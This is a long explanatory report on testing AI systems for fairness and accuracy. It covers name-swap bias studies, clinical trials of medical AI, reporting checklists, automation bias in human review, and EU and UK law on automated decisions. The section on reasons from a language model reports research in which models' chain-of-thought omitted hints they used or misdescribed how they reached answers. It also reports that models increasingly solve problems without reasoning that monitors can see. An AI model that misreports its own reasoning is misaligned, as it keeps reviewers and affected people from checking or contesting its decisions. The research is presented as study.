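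*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores (2026)* tries to find a more stable measure. It takes questions from three fairness benchmarks, has models explain their reasoning before answering, and measures how firmly they keep their position and how receptive they are to the positions of others. The patterns for eight open-weight models were stable across the three benchmarks. This stability would solve part of the problem with red teaming, but it would not show whether a model that holds its position well in these discussions treats claimants or pupils fairly.

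### Names in ChatGPT conversations

The most realistic large test of a chatbot came from researchers at its developer, OpenAI. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) studied whether ChatGPT responded differently to its own users depending on their names. When OpenAI first published the results in October 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory function had stored it from an earlier conversation.

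The researchers sent the first message from real chats to the model again with different stored names, typical of women or men and of four racial or ethnic groups. They repeated this across millions of interactions with six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man, for instance, would represent a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which response had gone to whom. When they did so in an earlier version, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference harmful.

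Because responses vary even when the name stays the same, some pairs fit a stereotype by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the pairs that fit it in reverse:

score = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair fits the reverse).

One message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Anthony, 95% of the responses were about engineering. When it was Ashley, only about half were. If every pair with education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony counts as a harmful stereotype, the score is roughly

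0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45.

If both users had received each kind of project half the time, a quarter of the pairs would have matched the stereotype and a quarter would have reversed it, giving a score of zero.

Such large differences were rare. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the study, reports a rate of harmful stereotypes of around 0.1% overall and up to around 1% in some domains with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate, and writing a story was the task with the most stereotypes. A separate comparison of 100,000 chats with GPT-4o-mini found no significant difference in the quality of responses by gender or race. Style differed slightly. GPT-4o judged the response to a woman's name to be the simpler one in 53% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference, but human raters agreed only weakly with its judgments of simplicity.

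The value of these figures depends on whether GPT-4o recognises harmful stereotypes. To check this, the researchers asked people to rate a small sample of responses to public messages (50 pairs for gender). They also tried other models as judges. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human rating and, in brackets, how often the model and the human raters agreed on the direction of the stereotype.

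| Groups compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 (90%) | 0.82 (87%) |
| Asian and White | 0.75 (68%) | 0.77 (68%) |
| Black and White | 0.67 (74%) | 0.66 (46%) |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 (42%) | 0.69 (58%) |

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that, as judges, models from other companies did not agree with human raters substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is broadly true, but Llama's ratings correlated much more strongly with human ratings for the comparison between Hispanic and White names. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o detected fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. Since GPT-4o was less reliable at judging race, this is weak evidence that racial stereotypes were rarer.

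The study supports only the conclusion that a stored name seldom led these models to give a stereotyped first response. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people in different groups also write differently and about different topics, and changing the name doesn't test how the model responds to those differences. The test covered mainly English messages and did not follow conversations beyond the first response. The average also includes many requests, such as travel tips, that have little to do with health, education, work or benefits.

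Names may not be equivalent inputs. A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may keep a common name whole and break a rarer one into pieces. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry? (2026)* argues that testers should establish that names are tokenized comparably before interpreting differences in the model's responses to them. Otherwise they may attribute to race or gender an effect that comes partly from how common a name is. Separating the two effects helps identify the cause and the remedy, but a user who gets a worse answer because of an uncommon name is harmed either way.

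All six models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI said in 2024 that the method was now part of its standard evaluations and would inform deployment decisions. A year later it published a test for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias on this test than previous models, and that bias was greatest in response to emotionally charged messages. The model sometimes expressed opinions of its own, covered one side more fully or used language that escalated the user's emotions. A model could do well on this test and still give women and men different career advice.

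Other organisations can use the name-based method with their own chatbots. A benefits agency could replay claimants' first messages under different names, which would test the chatbot on the people it serves and the questions they ask. The main difficulty would be testing enough messages. If the agency replayed 1,000 and found no stereotyped pair, it could rule out a rate above about 0.3%, which is still three times the overall rate OpenAI measured.

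## Showing that medical AI is accurate when its output is text

A chatbot can treat every group of patients equally and still give all of them poor advice, so hospitals also need evidence that a system is accurate. Medical researchers have an established way to test systems that return a score or a class. They compare the output with recorded diagnoses, repeat the comparison at hospitals that did not help develop the system, and then run a trial to see whether care improves.

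### Validating a classifier

Sensitivity is the medical name for the true positive rate. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, or the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not flag. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. In the 2021 study by Wong and colleagues, Epic's sepsis tool had an area under this curve (AUC) well below the company's own figures.

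In that study, the tool also had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, of 12%, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. These figures give a better idea of what the tool was like to use. Out of 100 patients with sepsis, it would catch 33 and miss 67. It would also flag about 242 patients without sepsis, because 33 correct alerts are 12% of 275 alerts.

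Results varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the tool, which Epic has since replaced. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Precision was still low, which is common when a disease is rare. For example, if 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 of them and 98 others, so only 14% of its alerts are correct. The study advises each hospital to validate the tool locally.

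Even an accurate tool may not improve care, so the last step is a trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and to help them find cancers. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one approach or the other between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

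The trial had a clear ground truth, because a cancer found between two screenings counted as missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates of such cancers as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 missed cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on the sensitivities, radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, so the gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is still much stronger evidence than a test on old scans, and it shows that AI-supported screening missed no more cancers while reducing radiologists' work.

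### Measuring errors in a text

Part of this method carries over to generated text. Suppose a patient's record contains 20 facts that the next doctor needs. A language model writes a summary with 18 statements, of which 17 are among those facts and one is a fabrication. Then

omission rate = 3/20 = 15%

fabrication rate = 1/18 = 5.6%.

The omission rate is 1 minus sensitivity, and the fabrication rate is 1 minus precision. Specificity has no equivalent, since nobody can count the false statements the model could have made but didn't. Nor can we draw an ROC curve, because a finished summary has no score to set a threshold on.

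Someone also has to decide which 20 facts matter, and two doctors might choose differently. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) points out that medicine often has no single correct answer, and that overlap measures such as ROUGE may miss both fabrications and omissions.

Errors also differ in seriousness. Leaving out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient, while leaving out a childhood tonsillectomy rarely matters, but each adds five percentage points to the omission rate.

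### How clinicians and models grade text

Researchers therefore often ask clinicians to grade the text. The graders may use a rubric, which is a set of questions with fixed answer levels, or a taxonomy that sorts errors by type. AI Consult is an example of how much the choice of question matters. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses this tool during patient visits. A language model reads the clinician's notes and warns of possible mistakes.

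In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024.

| What the physicians looked for | Records |
|---|---|
| Guidance in line with local guidelines | 1,455 (99%) |
| A fabrication | 50 (3.4%) |
| An actively harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |
| A risk in the clinician's first notes that was fully removed | 118 (8.0%) |

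Harmful recommendations appeared in 115 records, though the first line alone would make the tool look almost faultless. Only 14 records failed on guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 passed that check. At least 65 of the 115 contained no fabrication, so a count of fabrications would have missed them too. The clinicians' final notes still included 67 of the harmful recommendations.

Such figures are only useful if different graders would reach similar verdicts. Simple agreement can be misleading when most outputs are good. Suppose two physicians each call 92% of outputs safe but choose them at random. They will still agree on

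0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853,

or 85% of outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two physicians actually agree on 92% of outputs, kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. They agree much less about which outputs are unsafe than the 92% figure suggests.

A language model can grade far more text than physicians have time to read, but its grades need checking against theirs. Within OpenAI's study of user names, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters varied widely. Before using a model as a grader, a hospital should have the model and several clinicians grade the same sample of notes, to see whether the model disagrees with the clinicians more than they disagree with each other.

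### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have also tested AI Consult in the later stages of the traditional sequence. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by a team from Penda Health and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that followed in 2025. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, while 51 others worked without it. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The 9,691 patients did not know which group their clinician was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning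 with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Two physicians judged each reported failure separately, and a third decided if they still disagreed after discussion.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Better rating for the recorded diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
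| Better rating for the recorded treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, yet the adjusted odds ratio is below 1, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly between clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another supplied 90 with it and 585 without. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

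The notes clearly improved, but clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them, so the physicians grading the notes may have been partly grading the model's own writing. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre, announced the results under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans support that title, but there was no clear change in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs.

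Good advice also had limited influence. The physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases.

Researchers in the mammography trial could count missed cancers, but there is no such obvious outcome for a tool that comments on any complaint a patient brings to a clinic. Agweyu and colleagues say which outcome to use remains an open question. Deaths and hospital admissions are the most meaningful outcomes, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. By the time such a trial ends, the clinics may well be using a different model.

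### When patients ask the questions

In the Kenyan clinics, a trained person decided what to write down and which advice to ignore. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when members of the public have to make these decisions.

Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed possible diagnoses, which the researchers combined into a list of acceptable answers. This is a sensible way to establish ground truth when several answers can be right, but revising cases until everyone agrees probably excludes cases doctors would disagree on.

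The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on web searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
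| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

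Part of the problem was that participants left important information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Participants also struggled to choose between the chatbots' suggestions. A chatbot named 2.21 possible conditions on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

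Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One got the advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several instances a model scored above 80% on the questions, while participants using it got fewer than 20% of the matching cases right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different cases from the real participants.

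The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models would do better on the cases when working without a user. They may also be better at asking for missing symptoms, but only another test with real users could show how much that helps. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well today's chatbots perform. The study is still good evidence that an exam score or a simulated conversation cannot replace a test with the people who will use the system.

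### The same case with a different patient

An accuracy test usually gives a model one version of each case, so it does not show whether the advice would change for a different patient. Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York ran what amounts to a medical version of the name-swap test. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025).

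According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. They were also significantly more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported.

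A physician grading one recommendation at a time might approve nearly all of them, because offering a mental health assessment is seldom wrong in itself. Reviewers can see the bias only by comparing many versions of the same case. Clinicians still have to judge which differences are justified, since a homeless patient, for example, may need a different discharge plan.

### Two reporting checklists compared

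Two checklists record which parts of the older approach medical researchers decided to keep when reporting studies of language models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, with 52 subitems, that a study of a medical prediction model should report. Gallifant and colleagues adapted this list for language models as TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 items and 50 subitems. Of these subitems, 32 apply to every study, and the rest apply only to certain tasks or study designs.

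| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and place in care | 3a, 3b | Kept (3a, 3b) |
| Ethics, funding, conflicts of interest, data and code | 17, 18 | Kept (13, 14) |
| Study protocol, registration and patient involvement | 18c, 18d, 19 | Kept only for studies in care settings (14c, 14d, 15) |
| Performance measures | Such as discrimination (AUC), calibration and clinical utility (12e) | Changed to consistency, relevance, accuracy and errors (7a), and how the measures relate to real use and human judgment (7b) |
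| People who assess outcomes | Qualifications and demographics (8b) | Instructions and agreement between assessors added (7d) |
| Results | Confidence intervals and key subgroups (23a) | Chosen measures or human evaluation (17) |
| Description of the model | Formula, code or other access to the full model (22) | Name, version and last training date (6a) |
| Fairness methods and known health inequalities | 14, 3c | No separate items; fairness comes under interpretation (19a) |
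| Input variables | 9a–9c | Dropped |
| Justification of sample size | 10 | Dropped |
| Blinding of assessors | 8c | Dropped |
| Dates of the oldest and newest text | None | Added (5c) |
| Prompts and settings such as temperature | None | Added (6c, 9a, 9b) |
| How people or models labelled the data | None | Added (8a–8c) |
| Computing resources | None | Added (12) |
| Level of autonomy and human oversight | None | Added (19d) |

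The additions mostly address real differences between the two kinds of system. Without the prompt, settings and version, readers can't tell which system the researchers tested. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* notes that a language model's training data may overlap with the test data. The dates of the texts help readers judge whether overlap is likely.

Some of the omissions are harder to justify. A study of generated summaries needs a large enough sample as much as a study of risk scores does. Blinding may matter even more, because physicians who know that a model wrote a note might grade it differently. TRIPOD-LLM does ask researchers to discuss statistical uncertainty, and Gallifant and colleagues say they considered fairness throughout. But a study could follow the checklist without reporting results by subgroup, and so miss the kind of difference that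 Omar and colleagues found. It could also list the types of error without reporting their severity.

Similarly, calibration means little for a discharge letter, but a language model that estimates a patient's risk of death should be as well calibrated as any other risk score. TRIPOD-LLM covers such forecasts but doesn't mention calibration, so researchers studying a model that produces risk scores would do well to follow both checklists.

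Neither checklist sets a standard of accuracy, and following one does not make a study good. Many researchers don't report even the basics. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight chatbot studies and found that none gave its prompts in full and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied that checklist to kidney medicine studies and found that many left out details of the prompts and few addressed fairness or how clinics would use the model. A hospital could not use such a report to recreate the system and test it on its own patients.

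## Explanations and human review

Explanation and human review are meant to protect people when a system gets an individual case wrong. Both developed around systems that turn a few known facts into one result.

### Explaining a score

Suppose an employer scores applicants with the formula

score = 20 + 4 × years of experience + 0.5 × test mark + 10 × certificate,

where "certificate" is 1 for applicants who hold one and 0 for the rest. The pass mark is 70 and the average applicant scores 76. An applicant with two years' experience, a test mark of 70 and no certificate scores 20 + 8 + 35 + 0 = 63. Each feature's contribution to the shortfall is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average.

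| Feature | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 2 | 5 | 4 × (2 − 5) = −12 |
| Test mark | 70 | 60 | 0.5 × (70 − 60) = +5 |
| Certificate | 0 | 0.6 | 10 × (0 − 0.6) = −6 |

The contributions add up to −13, the gap between 63 and 76. The employer can turn the largest negative ones into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "limited experience" and "no certificate". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons this specifically, however complex the model. The applicant can then dispute a reason, for example because the employer miscounted their years of experience, or act on it. Getting the certificate would raise this applicant's score to 73.

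Contributions are harder to separate when features interact. If the certificate counts only for people with at least three years' experience, its effect depends on whether the calculation has already included experience. Shapley values, from game theory, handle this by adding the features one at a time and averaging each feature's effect on the score over every possible order (six orders for three features). For a simple formula like the one above, the results match the table. The analyst still has to choose what to substitute for features that haven't been added yet, and different choices give different values.

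An accurate explanation can also describe a bad model. Even correct explanations of every score from the hospital algorithm that predicted costs might not have revealed that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

### Reasons from a language model

A deployer could apply the same method to a language model that scores CVs, by deleting passages and running it again. But a CV with half its sentences missing is unlike anything the model normally receives, and a long CV has far too many combinations of deletions to try. Asking the model for its reasons is much easier. The model may give them after the answer or write out its working beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought. In both cases, the reasons are also generated text, and the answer may not have come from them.

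Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for treating such text as a faithful explanation:

- Each step matters. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- The conclusion depends on the steps, and not on something else that the text leaves out.
- The text includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
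- The reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic or the relevant law. This one is less strict, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Their review collects many cases in which a model's stated reasoning did not match how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers inserted a suggested answer into the question. When the models adopted it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table, but when asked for its method, it described carrying the one. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 21.7% still relied on them as an account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

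Hint tests may exaggerate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any explanation in ordinary language compresses what happened, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. This is a fair point about models in general, but it is less reassuring for a rejected applicant if the omitted factor decided the case.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried a more practical test, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is

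gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it has removed a quarter of the errors and the gain is 0.25. Giving the observer the employer's formula would produce a gain of 1, since anyone with the formula can calculate the next score. Gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

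The explanations were informative, but most of the errors remained. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and kill four men, on the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the victims, it intervened. But such failures were not concentrated on protected characteristics. In an income-prediction task, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference.

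Researchers disagree about why the explanations help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no information about that process. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, and took this as a sign of some self-knowledge. Both could be partly right, since a model's explanation might reflect its general tendencies and still misreport the cause of a particular decision, which is what the person affected wants to know.

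A third approach tests the stated reason directly. In Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, the "candidates" are answers to quiz questions, not job applicants. Small open models chose one answer and said what information another lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing information was already there. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that information and asked again. In one set of runs, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not replicate with a second set of models. Employers could use the same method by adding the missing qualification to a CV and checking whether the model still rejects it. They have reason to check, because Roy and colleagues found that models' hiring decisions often diverged from their stated justifications.

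Newer models may leave reviewers less reasoning to check. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, one of the trends behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better basic training, so the ability will probably keep growing.

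When a model is used for drafting, links to the source text may be more useful than an explanation of what happened inside the model. A manager reading a summary of a care file mainly needs to know where each statement came from, and a link to the passage in the file shows this. However, these links don't reveal facts that the summary left out.

### What reviewers let through

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers had documented it in aviation, medicine and the military by 2010, and found that people skip checks most when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, so text output may make the bias worse.

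In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review (University of Washington, 2025). In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested such review with 528 people recruited online and analysed 1,526 screening decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. All the candidates were men. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and copied the moderate bias from real models.

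The table gives results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager. Because participants had to choose three people, they normally had to favour one group.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
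| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

When the system's bias was moderate, the reviewers reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted only slightly when the bias was extreme. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant shifted towards them in some conditions.

The design made it easy to agree with the recommendation, though, because the four main candidates were about equally qualified. Participants could follow it without choosing a weaker candidate, and may have used it to break a tie. Most also had little or no experience of hiring. The experiment shows that review is a poor defence against bias between similar candidates, where no single choice looks wrong, but it doesn't show that recruiters would accept a clearly weaker candidate.

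Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review, and planted errors in four of the replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a missed sign of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

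In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 drafts had errors, about 33 faulty replies would reach patients. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only five dealt properly with the error in a child's case, and one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

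This was a small simulation with no real patients and no comparison group of doctors writing replies unaided, so it can't show whether the drafts made care worse. Real errors may be easier or harder to spot than these four. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so doctors using a more reliable model would see errors less often and might well check less carefully.

### Checking a paragraph

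A recruiter who doubts the score of 63 in the first example can check three facts against the CV. A discharge summary may contain 18 statements, and the reviewer has to find the source of each one. This checks only what the model wrote. To find what it left out, such as the signs of ketoacidosis in the patient's message, the reviewer also has to read the source material, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save.

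Suppose a case file takes 20 minutes to read and ten more to summarise. A model that writes the summary in seconds saves the full 30 minutes only if nobody checks its work. If someone reads the whole file to check the summary, the model saves at most ten minutes, and less if the summary needs correcting.

Studies of doctors' messages to patients show this trade-off. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing them could cancel out that gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. According to Dartmouth's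 *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations, editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

Frequent edits do not prove that reviewers are checking drafts carefully either. A doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone without noticing that the advice is wrong.

### What the law counts as human involvement

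Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

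In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the bank did not calculate the score and SCHUFA did not refuse the loan.

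In February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract and the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A bare formula is not enough, but telling people how different data would have changed the result may help. The employer in the first example could easily tell them that. A company using a language model would take a risk by relying on the model's stated reasons, because it often can't show that those reasons produced the result. The company could at least change the input, run the model again several times and report what happened.

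The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a different approach, letting organisations make significant automated decisions more freely if they tell people, let them object and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that means. A caseworker approving every recommendation within seconds would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

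Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it, and they should stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of" the output, even if a person was fully involved. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027.

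None of these rules settles whether they cover a generated summary that influences a decision. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a numerical score, but its reasoning could extend to a summary that ends with "not suitable for this role" if the recruiter nearly always agrees, because the recruiter is then drawing strongly on its conclusion. A summary that only condenses the file is a harder case. The recruiter still forms a judgment, but from facts that the model selected, and cannot consider an illness that the summary omits. A court might reasonably find human involvement there, even though the person affected would have lost the benefit of it.

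The AI Act probably applies more broadly, since it covers systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates whatever form the output takes. A developer could argue that its summariser is exempt because it does only preparatory work, but this exemption is not available to systems that profile people. Describing an applicant's strengths and weaknesses looks a lot like profiling. If Article 86 applies, the deployer will need to have kept the summary, because the main elements of the decision may have come from it.

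### Designing a review that catches errors

In some experiments, reviewers did much better than Biro's doctors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI's reading was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120, adopting the wrong reading met the trial's definition of harm. The pathologists could compare a short answer with the sample in front of them, so their task was closer to checking a score than checking a letter.

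Asking reviewers for their own judgment first gives them a view to compare with the AI's, but the AI can still mislead them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched to the AI's answer, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial of diagnosis with more encouraging results. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, although they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

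Explanations are a less reliable aid. *AI Consilium* (2026) also cites an experiment in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The evidence for training is also mixed. When Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening, choices that went against stereotypes rose by about 13%. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

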